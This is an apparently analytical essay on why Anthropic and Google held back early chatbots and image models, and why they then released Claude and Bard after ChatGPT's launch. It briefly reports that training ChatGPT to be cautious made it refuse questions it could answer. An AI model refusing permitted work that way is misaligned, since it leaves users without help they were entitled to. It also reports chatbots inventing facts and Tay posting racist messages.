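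The policy also fits Anthropic's wider argument that safety researchers need to train models near the frontier, because some dangers appear only in very large models and some safety methods work only on them. Training such models risks adding to the competition that Anthropic fears. By keeping Claude in the laboratory, the company could do the research without a public launch.

### Why Anthropic released Claude in March 2023

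Anthropic said it released Claude because the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had become smaller. This wording implies that Claude had been well ahead in 2022 and was still somewhat ahead when deployment began. Anthropic gave no scores to support either claim. OpenAI released GPT-4 later that month, so Anthropic was probably comparing Claude with ChatGPT and the other GPT-3.5 models.

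If the model in HELM was typical of what Anthropic had, Anthropic had no such lead on exam questions. The claim is more plausible for conversation. ChatGPT gave consumers something similar to Claude about three months later, counting from late August, or six to nine months later, counting from spring. No published test compares the Claude of 2022 with the first ChatGPT, so they can be matched only as the same kind of product.

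In his 2026 account, Amodei gives a different reason for the release. Another company had launched a chatbot, the race had begun, and holding Claude back no longer prevented anything. The two reasons would usually lead to the same decision, but not when a company has a model far ahead of any available to the public. If the company only wants to avoid starting a race, it could release that model once someone else has started one, but it should still withhold the model if it wants to avoid raising the public frontier.

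In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at the very front. The commenter found that reasonable but pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have released Claude while it was still better than anything public. The commenter suggested that Claude might have been ahead of public systems but behind private ones. GPT-4 fits this explanation, because OpenAI had finished training it the previous August.

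### Did the delay slow a race?

Amodei's "few months" is roughly the longest gain possible given the dates. If Anthropic had launched Claude as soon as training finished in late August, it would have preceded ChatGPT by three months. Counting from spring, the head start could have been six months or more. Preparing for a launch would have shortened both leads. The estimate also depends on a chatbot from a little-known company exciting competitors as much as ChatGPT did.

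A race could also start if companies merely expected a rival to launch. According to press reports, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 because it feared that another company would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI's leaders were already acting as though they were in a race. Withholding Claude had not stopped companies from suspecting that their competitors were building chatbots, and by then Google and Anthropic had both published papers about theirs.

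One commenter in the LessWrong thread had a best guess that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there saw or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave no evidence and put the probability at only about 30%. OpenAI already had InstructGPT, the GPT-3.5 models and a finished GPT-4, so it had its own reasons to build a chatbot. A Claude demonstration might have affected the timing, but it is much less likely to have given OpenAI the idea.

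Others in the discussion replied that even a leak would not make the delay pointless. They ranked a developer's options by how much each speeds up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building in secret, building something that competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and releasing it. By this ranking, Anthropic's choice did less harm than a launch would have, and OpenAI was responsible for the excitement after ChatGPT because it chose to release it. They also argued that Anthropic deserved credit for resisting a strong temptation, since start-ups normally rush out whatever they have.

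The critics accepted the ranking but were not reassured by it, as Anthropic's defenders were, because an action can be harmful even if several worse ones were available. News of a result may also give competitors most of what they need, because once they know that a method works, they know where to put their effort. On this view, the important decision was to train Claude at all, and withholding it reduced the damage only a little. Perrigo reports a similar criticism from outside the forum, that Anthropic adds to competitive pressure just by building frontier models. The company's history gives the critics some support, since Anthropic says that members of its founding team led the work on GPT-3, which helped persuade Google and others to build very large models.

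The defenders seem right that a public launch would have been a stronger push than a private model, though the critics also seem right that the private model was not harmless. The size of the difference is unknown. Measuring it would require knowing when OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT if Anthropic had not existed, and no published account includes that information.

Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. If releasing a model is also better for a company whether or not its rival waits, then one company's waiting gives the other no reason to wait. By this analogy, Anthropic could expect to gain some time by waiting, but not to keep OpenAI from releasing a chatbot. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the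 incentives so that companies no longer faced such a choice.

### The delay as a costly signal

Even if the delay hardly slowed anyone, others might have learned something about Anthropic from it. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the delay as an example of a costly signal, which it defines as a statement or action whose sender will lose money, reputation or political support if they fail to follow through. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

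CSET argues that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more believable by waiting until another company had launched a similar product and giving up revenue in the meantime. In its view, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage. It classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, one paid over time rather than upfront. The label fits fairly well, because the main loss came as ChatGPT gained users Claude might have had.

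The logic of such signals can be put in a simple inequality. Let *c* be the revenue lost by waiting, *r* the value of the reputation gained, and *s* the value that a company places on avoiding a race for its own sake. The company waits if

$$r + s > c.$$

A company that does not care about races has *s* = 0 and waits only if *r* is greater than *c*. Waiting is therefore evidence of concern about races only when the reputation is worth less than the lost revenue. With *c* = 10 and *r* = 4, an indifferent company would release its model, while one with *s* = 8 would wait. If *r* were 12, both would wait, and an observer could not infer from the delay whether a company cared about races.

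Nobody has measured how much Anthropic lost or gained by holding back. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, but he doesn't explain his estimate. He also reports that many people in AI safety took it as proof that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim, a reputation that can attract employees and investors. Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how large either amount would be. Few people expected a chatbot to become as popular as ChatGPT did, so the company may have believed it was giving up much less than it was.

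Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back could signal restraint only to people who knew about it. Outsiders could learn from Anthropic's papers and from HELM that the company had capable assistants, but it did not publicly explain the decision until it was already releasing Claude. OpenAI's leaders therefore had no public promise of restraint to rely on when they launched ChatGPT. If they had heard about Claude, as rumoured, they may have learned that a rival had a good chatbot without learning that the rival planned to withhold it, which would have given them a reason to hurry.

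*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to stand for. Anthropic could hardly have faked the existence of its assistants, given its papers and Stanford's test. The motive is much easier to fake, because any company can say afterwards that it held back a product out of caution when the product was not ready. A promise made in advance, with conditions that outsiders can check, is harder to fake. In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it planned to promise to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate both their capability and their safety.

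## Why did Google not release its chatbots and image models?

Anthropic's leaders say they delayed mainly for fear of starting a race. People who worked at Google give more varied reasons for keeping Meena and LaMDA from the public: safety rules, the company's reputation, the accuracy people expect of a search engine, the threat to search advertising, and a failure to foresee what people would do with a chatbot. The worry about harmful or embarrassing output has the most evidence and also applies to image models. Concern about advertising revenue probably made Google more cautious about chatbots, but it hardly explains why the company withheld Imagen and Parti.

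### The refused launches

The fullest account is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business also published as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Much of it relies on unnamed current and former employees, though a few sources are named.

The chatbot Meena started around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube. According to Business Insider (2023), Noam Shazeer, who later joined him, recalled that De Freitas recruited colleagues who ignored their day jobs to help. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the type of network behind Meena, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he called Meena an "internal viral sensation" at Google.

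The team wanted outsiders to use it too, even if only in a limited form. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, giving researchers a version while withholding the model from the public. Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that leadership cited the company's principles on safety and fairness.

From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for simple tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers to users' questions, but executives would not agree to a public demonstration. When Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's conference in May 2021, he played two prerecorded conversations in which the chatbot spoke as Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after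 a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their own company in November. Its service, Character.AI, lets people create and talk to characters such as Socrates or a psychologist. It opened as a public beta in September 2022 and logged hundreds of thousands of interactions within weeks, according to McKay in *Character.AI Cofounders Return to Google*. Consumers could hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot from two of LaMDA's main developers about two months before ChatGPT came out, but nobody outside Google could compare it with LaMDA.

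If Blake Lemoine is right, Google came closest to a wider release in May 2022. Lemoine was an engineer who became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him that year after he published conversations with it. He told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its 2022 conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. A Google spokesman said more generally that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

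### Safety and fairness rules

Google published seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense identify possible drone targets. The principles committed the company to limiting unfair bias and to building and testing its AI for safety. Anyone reviewing a proposed launch could cite them as grounds for rejecting it.

Nemade is a good source on the first refusal because he was working on the chatbot at the time and remembers a specific reason for it. Google's safety tests of LaMDA suggest that the reason was real. In April 2026 Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the version he had seen inside Google was "a lot more toxic" than the one outsiders eventually tried, according to PPC Land. He also said it had not had enough RLHF, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back,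 Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). That matches Google's description of how it trained LaMDA.

Safety rules can explain why a particular version failed a review, but they explain less well why Google had not produced one that passed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by April 2022. Google had far more money and staff than either company, and more than two years passed between the Meena paper and ChatGPT. If Google had wanted to launch a chatbot and had seen toxic replies as the only obstacle, it would presumably have hurried to use RLHF to reduce them.

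Google's refusal to give outside researchers access is also odd if its only aim was to protect users. A few dozen specialists who know that a chatbot may say vile things run little risk from it, and they might have found faults that Google had missed. But a leaked transcript could still have embarrassed the company, which suggests that Google also cared about its reputation.

Google's public position stayed much the same after ChatGPT appeared. Five days after the launch, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, spoke at a conference about the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that the company had to consider (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). A spokesman later told the Journal that a research prototype was far from a product that people could safely use every day, and that Google had to be more careful than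 small start-ups.

### Tay, Gebru and Lemoine

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day users had goaded it into posting racist messages and support for Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some Google employees had Tay in mind while De Freitas was developing Meena. According to Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade said in October 2023 that Tay and public relations were the main things that had held Meena back. Nemade thought OpenAI hardly cared about public relations and was willing to release a system and then improve it with its users.

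Earlier that year, Nemade had instead told the Journal that the reason was Google's AI principles. The two explanations could both be true if the principles were the formal reason and executives feared embarrassment. Shazeer gave a16z a similar explanation, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, came close to saying this at the December 2022 staff meeting that Gizmodo describes. They warned that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products. A user who read a hateful or false reply from a Google chatbot might start to doubt Google's search results too, whereas a start-up has no such products to damage. Their remarks are stronger evidence than most of the later recollections, because the two executives were speaking to their own staff while LaMDA was still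 closed.

Tay was an imperfect precedent for Meena and LaMDA because Microsoft had designed it to learn from its conversations on Twitter, so users could teach it what to say. Meena and LaMDA had fixed parameters before anyone talked to them. Users could still provoke them into offensive replies, but couldn't change how the chatbot replied to everyone else, as Tay's users had. Google could have explained this to the public, but a screenshot of a racist reply would have reached more people than the explanation.

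The dispute over Timnit Gebru made it riskier for Google to release a language model. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, had written a paper about the risks of large language models. In late 2020 she said Google had fired her because she refused to retract the paper and then complained in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. If Google had released a large language model soon afterwards and it had produced bigoted replies, people would have taken them as proof that she was right. In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai presented LaMDA.

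Lemoine, an engineer who knew the technology, had come to believe that the chatbot had feelings, so Google had reason to expect that some of the public would too. Google said that his claim had no merit and that he had broken its rules on employment and data security. Robison (2022) reports in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I. isn’t sentient* that by September Pichai was publicly citing the failings of Google's own voice assistant as evidence that AI was not sentient.

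Tay was the only one of these episodes early enough to have influenced every refusal. Google first turned down a limited release of Meena by 2020, before or around the time of the Gebru dispute and well before Lemoine's claim. De Freitas and Shazeer had also left Google by the time he made it. At most, his claim stopped one release that Google was considering in 2022, and the only evidence for that is his own account.

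Google's papers are harder to explain if the company simply feared embarrassment. It published LaMDA's failure rates, described Imagen's bias towards lighter skin and showed an image in which Parti drew the wrong number of apples. Journalists could have written an unflattering story about any of these. But in the papers, Google's researchers chose the examples and supplied the context, which the company could not do for strangers' conversations with a chatbot. The papers also earned Google scientific credit.

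### The accuracy of a search engine

Dean gave a fuller explanation in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. He said Google had judged chatbots by the standard of search, where answers should ideally be right every time. The models of the period made things up too often to come near that standard. He said Google also wanted to deal with offensive replies before a release.

LaMDA's weak results on groundedness support him. People who used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared such models to a child who thinks they have to answer and makes up something plausible.

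A false answer from a chatbot is also more clearly Google's fault than a false web page in its search results. A web page has its own author and readers can compare it with other results, whereas a chatbot generates a single answer, often without a source. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that years of measuring search quality had perhaps given Google a higher bar for releases than other companies had.

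But a chatbot could be useful without replacing a search engine. De Freitas had wanted to build something that could hold a conversation, and Character.AI showed that many people would talk to invented characters whose factual accuracy hardly mattered. Nemade's team had thought of video game characters with complex personalities, and of a bot that would phone people to get them out of awkward situations. Google could have tried any of these without promising correct answers, as long as it did not hold every product that used a language model to the standard of a search engine.

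Accuracy was a real concern, but Google also relaxed the standard when circumstances changed. It told the Journal in 2023 that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that because there was now so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to give testers Bard even though it wasn't perfect.

### Search advertising and running costs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot that answers in a paragraph leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results, and the user may have no reason to click on anything. The Journal's sources said that executives worried a public demonstration could hurt this business as well as Google's reputation.

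The most direct testimony comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who worked for Google from 2015 to 2024 and now leads engineering for Codex, OpenAI's programming product. In August 2026 he posted on X that DeepMind had built something like ChatGPT, first called LMChat, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jay's *赛博义父Tibo爆料* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Sottiaux said he had been on the team. According to *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that Google held the chatbot back because it might compete with search, and that DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that could disrupt Google's existing business.

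Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later worked at Google, recalled similar arguments about LaMDA in a 2025 podcast. According to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he said that about half of the people at Google were "brutal skeptics". He said they objected that LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business.

Suleyman said the other half of Google thought LaMDA was the future of search. This is the main problem with the advertising explanation, because a company that expects chatbots to replace search has a reason to build the replacement before a competitor does. Reid told the Journal that from early 2022 Google had internal demonstrations of search products with answers from tools like LaMDA. The company saw the most promise in questions with no single right answer, where a link might not satisfy the user. Concern about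 advertising might have slowed such a product, but it did not stop Google from preparing one.

If a chatbot summarises web pages, fewer people visit the websites that supply Google's search engine with material, and Google already had long-running disputes with news publishers about traffic. Executives wanted to include links to sources partly for this reason. The effect on websites was another commercial reason for caution, although it applies much more to answers inside search than to a separate chatbot for entertainment.

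The cost of running the models is another possible commercial reason. Nemade, Suleyman, Dean and Pichai don't mention it in the explanations reported from these interviews, but a rough calculation shows how large it could have been. Producing a token takes about 2*N* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters, a third of what training on a token takes. Suppose that each of Assistant's 500 million monthly users had asked LaMDA for ten replies a month, that each reply had 50 tokens, and that LaMDA wrote five drafts every time. That makes 1.25 × 10¹² tokens a month, and the largest LaMDA would have needed

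$$2 \times (1.37 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.25 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is about as much computation as Google used to train LaMDA. At the efficiency of the training run, it would have kept about 2,000 chips busy all the time. The true number would have been higher, because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, and LaMDA would also have had to process the conversations.

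Such costs could have discouraged Google from putting LaMDA in a free product for hundreds of millions of people, especially one without advertisements. They can't explain why it refused to offer a small demonstration or give researchers access. Google could also have limited the number of users, charged developers as OpenAI did, or used the smallest LaMDA, which needed about a seventieth as much computation per token as the largest.

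### Uses that Google did not foresee

Dean also admitted in his interview that Google had not quite appreciated how useful chatbots could be for things that nobody would ask a search engine to do, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text. The admission is unflattering, and Dean, as Google's chief scientist, had no obvious reason to invent it.

Shazeer's account to Business Insider points the same way. Google, he said, did not believe that a chatbot would attract enough users to justify the risk to its reputation. In his view large companies were weighing "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it". That comparison can be written as a condition for launching:

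$$G > pL + S.$$

*G* is the expected gain from a launch, *p* the probability of a serious scandal, *L* the damage from a scandal, and *S* the search income lost to the company's own chatbot. With invented values for Google of *G* = 10, *p* = 0.1, *L* = 120 and *S* = 5, the expected loss, *pL* + *S*, is 17. This exceeds the expected gain, so Google does not launch. Even if the chatbot did not reduce search income, the expected loss from a scandal would be 12, and Google still would not launch. A start-up with the same chatbot, *G* and *p*, but with *L* = 5 and no search business, has an expected loss of 0.5 and launches. Google would also have launched if it had foreseen more uses and put *G* at 20.

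The different explanations can all be true, because each affects a different term in the formula. Toxic and false replies raise *p*, a famous brand raises *L*, advertising income raises *S*, and underestimating what people would do with a chatbot lowers *G*. Each could have contributed to the same refusal, and an executive who gave one of them as the reason would not have been lying.

De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues at Google that chatbots would revolutionise the way people search the internet and use computers. Dean recalls that many employees, shut in at home during the pandemic, enjoyed talking to Meena at lunchtime. But by his account, Google underestimated how useful a chatbot would be for everyday writing and reading.

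Google was also less likely to discover such uses because it did not let outsiders experiment with its models. OpenAI could see what developers built on GPT-3 and what they were paying for. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that the progress from one GPT model to the next was more obvious to people who used the models for programming than to those who used them only for language, and that OpenAI had seen the progress in programming.

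Google was already earning money from its language research through search, which may have made a chatbot seem less urgent. Pichai said that two of its transformer models, BERT and MUM, had brought some of the biggest improvements in search quality of the period. They helped the search engine understand queries and web pages. The risk of a scandal was much lower than with a chatbot because users never saw text that the models had written.

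### The recollections compared

Most of these explanations come from people speaking years later, and nearly all of the speakers had something to gain from the version they gave.

| Speaker | Role during the events | Position when speaking | Main reasons given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav Nemade | Product manager for the chatbot until 2020 | Former employee, 2023 | Public relations; Tay | Kantrowitz |
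| Noam Shazeer | Researcher on LaMDA until 2021 | Head of Character.AI, 2023 | Risk to the brand; doubts about demand | Business Insider; a16z |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Worked at Google until 2022 | Head of Microsoft's AI business, 2025 | Sceptics' worries about safety, accuracy and search | ITPro |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI division | Google's chief scientist, 2025 | Accuracy; offensive replies; uses not foreseen | Dwarkesh Podcast |
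| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive | Chief executive, 2026 | Toxic replies; a high standard of quality | PPC Land |
| Thibault Sottiaux | Member of DeepMind's LMChat team | Engineering lead for Codex at OpenAI, 2026 | Competition with search | IT之家; Jay |

The two men who still worked for Google when they spoke stressed safety and quality, and neither is reported to have mentioned advertising. The two who worked for its competitors, Microsoft and OpenAI, both mentioned the search business. This pattern is consistent with each side choosing the reasons that suited it. Shazeer and Nemade, who had both left Google by 2023, agree that reputation was a reason, although Shazeer was then running a company that profited from the idea that large firms were too timid.

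They also disagree about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept withholding its technology if OpenAI had not forced it to act. Pichai says Google was waiting until the product was good enough. Google said it was willing to give testers an imperfect Bard, which supports Nemade's account, at least on the timing. But Nemade had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so he knew less than Pichai about the company's plans for 2022.

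ITPro states that Suleyman was still at Google when ChatGPT launched. But Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI* reports that he started his next company, Inflection AI, seven months before the launch, and ITPro itself says that Inflection came first. He could therefore have seen the arguments over LaMDA up to the spring of 2022, but not Google's decisions in the last months before ChatGPT. His division of the company into two halves is also an impression, since no count of opinion within Google is known.

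News reports in August 2026 made the evidence for LMChat seem stronger than it is. Mint reported that Dean had revealed LMChat on 5 August, the day he announced that he was leaving Google for a start-up. Singh, in *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because*, describes a podcast video that surfaced after the announcement. But the quotations in both articles closely match an interview that Dwarkesh Podcast published on 12 February 2025. In the matching passage, Dean calls the chatbot Meena. He was still a senior Google employee at the time, and Google had already described Meena in a paper.

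The confusion may have started with the posts on X. According to Jay, an engineer at the image company Midjourney recalled Dean's old interview, and Sottiaux replied that the project Dean had mentioned was real and had first been called LMChat. The two men were probably talking about different chatbots. Dean described one from Google's own research group, which Google employees used during the lockdowns, while Sottiaux described a DeepMind product from about the end of 2021. Mint lists lost searches among the reasons for withholding LMChat, but the Dean quotations in its article concern accuracy and overlooked uses.

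The only named source on LMChat was on the team but now works for Google's main competitor. His comparison of LMChat with ChatGPT cannot be checked because no test results are known. His account of the rule on DeepMind's products is more informative. If it is right, DeepMind could not launch a chatbot on its own even when it had one ready. The rule would not explain Google's decisions about LaMDA, because LaMDA did not come from DeepMind.

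### AI Test Kitchen and the image models

In August 2022, Google began letting outsiders talk to LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app it had presented at its conference in May. The app offered only narrow demonstrations, which reduced the risk of the offensive and false replies Google feared. A conversation about dogs is less likely to lead to hateful remarks than one about politics, and a description of an imaginary place contains few facts to get wrong.

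Also in May 2022, by Lemoine's account, Google considered and then abandoned a release. It isn't clear whether he meant a more open version of the same app or something else. If he meant a more open version, the controversy limited the release but didn't stop it.

In 2020 Google's leadership had turned down even a limited release of Meena, but in 2022 it approved the app, a limited release of LaMDA. LaMDA had received extra safety training by then, which may have made the safety rules easier to satisfy. OpenAI had also opened GPT-3 to developers in the meantime, which made Google's refusal look more cautious. Google's release was still much more limited than Character.AI, which its former employees De Freitas and Shazeer opened to the public in September, a few weeks after Google admitted its first testers. Character.AI let people invent their own characters.

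The image models are the best test of the advertising explanation. A search for a picture of a raccoon in a top hat attracts few advertisements, so Imagen and Parti endangered little of Google's search income. If advertising had been the only obstacle, Google could have released them in 2022, or sold access to them as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. Instead it withheld both. The reasons in its papers, such as harassment, deepfakes and social bias, resemble those it gave for LaMDA. Concern for its reputation would also explain the decision, since a Google product that drew pornographic or racist pictures would have caused the same kind of scandal as a chatbot that praised Hitler.

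The other explanations fit the image models less well. Factual accuracy matters little in a picture that everyone knows is invented, though it matters more if people mistake the picture for a photograph. It is also hard to believe that Google failed to foresee demand after the summer of 2022, when public image generators had shown that people wanted such tools. Google still preferred to choose what outsiders saw. At an event in New York that November, it showed journalists its text-to-image systems and a coherent 45-second video story, Gizmodo reports, while the public got demonstrations with fixed options.

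This does not rule out advertising as a reason for withholding the chatbots, because Google may have had an additional worry about LaMDA that it did not have about Imagen. Google later released Bard well before it released Imagen, which suggests that search played a more specific role, because ChatGPT threatened the search business whether or not Google had its own chatbot.

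## Why did Google and Anthropic release chatbots within months of ChatGPT?

Google opened its chatbot Bard to consumers 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bard still made things up, as LaMDA had, and some of Google's reviewers thought it wasn't ready, so better technology can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT's success made a release more attractive to Google and waiting riskier. Anthropic launched Claude the same month as Bard. Its chief executive later said it did so because holding Claude back no longer prevented a race. Competition probably brought forward a release that Google would have made eventually, and the model it opened was far from its best.

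### ChatGPT's launch and reception

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a research preview for learning from users' feedback. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early in 2022, and developers had been able to pay for models from that series since March. OpenAI trained the model further on conversation and put it on a website that anybody could use for free.

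For the first stage of that training, people wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted InstructGPT's training examples into dialogue, mixed them with these conversations, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. Several rounds of RLHF followed, in which trainers chatted with the model and ranked alternative versions of its messages.

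OpenAI illustrated the result with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then imagined how he would have reacted to the visit. OpenAI chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT caught such errors. OpenAI had also trained both models with RLHF, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the difference.

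ChatGPT had much the same faults that had worried Google about LaMDA. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning gave the model no source of truth to learn from. Training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Training it on human answers could mislead it, because those answers might rely on facts the model hadn't learned. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions. The company released it anyway, with a filter for some unsafe content and a contest in which people who reported problems could win up to $500 in API credits.

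ChatGPT had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months, according to Bouchard. The second figure is widely repeated but usually traced to an outside estimate, so it is uncertain. Even if the true number was half that, Google now knew that tens of millions of people would use a chatbot that was often wrong. OpenAI began selling a subscription for $20 a month on 1 February 2023.

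### The "code red"

At a staff meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" and that it was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Gizmodo concluded from the meeting that Google did not plan to rush its models out.

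By then Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Citing a memo and an audio recording, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments until its May conference to help develop and release AI products. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future. Digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue the year before.

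Pichai also asked for help from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, more than three years after they had given up their daily roles. Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that they met executives to discuss the company's AI strategy. By late January, Google had told one AI team in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023), which cites CNBC.

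Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz, which cites a WIRED article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Counting back 100 days from Bard's opening gives 11 December, which fits the other reports of when the emergency began. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the project, recalled that Google had asked for "quality over speed, but fast".

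### Bing and Bard

Microsoft, which owns the much smaller search engine Bing, invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January, according to Fortune (2023). It scheduled an event for 7 February to show what it had done with OpenAI's technology. Google announced Bard the day before the event. Pichai said in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* that selected testers would get Bard first and the public would get it in the coming weeks.

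At its event, Microsoft (2023) introduced a version of Bing that could search the web, summarise what it found with links to the sources, and hold a conversation. Microsoft said Bing's new OpenAI model was more powerful than ChatGPT. By most accounts the model was an early version of GPT-4, so some consumers could use a form of it about five weeks before OpenAI released it under that name. Microsoft put most people on a waiting list and promised to admit millions within weeks.

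Bard's first widely noticed error appeared in Google's advertising. By the usual accounts, the sample answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet's shares closed nearly 8% lower on 8 February, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. Two days later, Fortune published *Despite a rocky start, Google’s A.I. chatbot Bard could beat out Microsoft’s* (2023).

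The error probably didn't cause the whole fall. Investors had seen Microsoft's new Bing the day before, and on the day of the fall Google showed more of Bard and an AI search tool at an event in Paris. According to Fox Business, Google had originally planned to discuss regional search features there. Shareholders may have been reacting to stronger competition from Microsoft as much as to a mistake about a telescope. Microsoft's preview also contained false statements, and within weeks the company limited the length of Bing's chats because some users had gotten disturbing replies.

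Google opened Bard on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. This time it warned them to expect mistakes. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) showed Bard getting the scientific name of a houseplant wrong and called the chatbot an "early experiment". Bard often offered several drafts of a reply, and users could press a button to get suggested Google searches for checking it. Google also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, much as Microsoft had.

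### Faster reviews and a lower bar

Google changed how it approved products as well as how quickly it built them. According to an internal presentation seen by The New York Times, the company set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google also looked for ways to let AI teams conduct their own reviews, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and called this disappointing. He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

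The most detailed account of the reviews is a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It draws on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. The workers said Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings as long as the company called it an experiment.

Google scored products for readiness in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Products still needed 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, instead of the 99% the group usually aimed for. Google lowered its own standard, but it isn't clear what the percentages measured, so they don't show how much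 more biased a product could be.

Employees who tried Bard before its release found serious faults. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could kill somebody. In February the message "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" reached nearly 7,000 people inside the company, many of whom agreed that Bard was often wrong on simple facts. In March some of Gennai's staff wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready.

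People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She said the decision wasn't solely hers. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Although the accounts differ on who made the decision, in both of them reviewers raised objections and Google went ahead, which makes the episode the best evidence that the company accepted more risk.

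Several ethics employees said speaking up had become pointless and Google had told them not to get in the way of new AI products. In January, Google had laid off at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance. It had also restricted the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts. Google said it did this to reduce toxicity, but some employees thought it was policing what they said.

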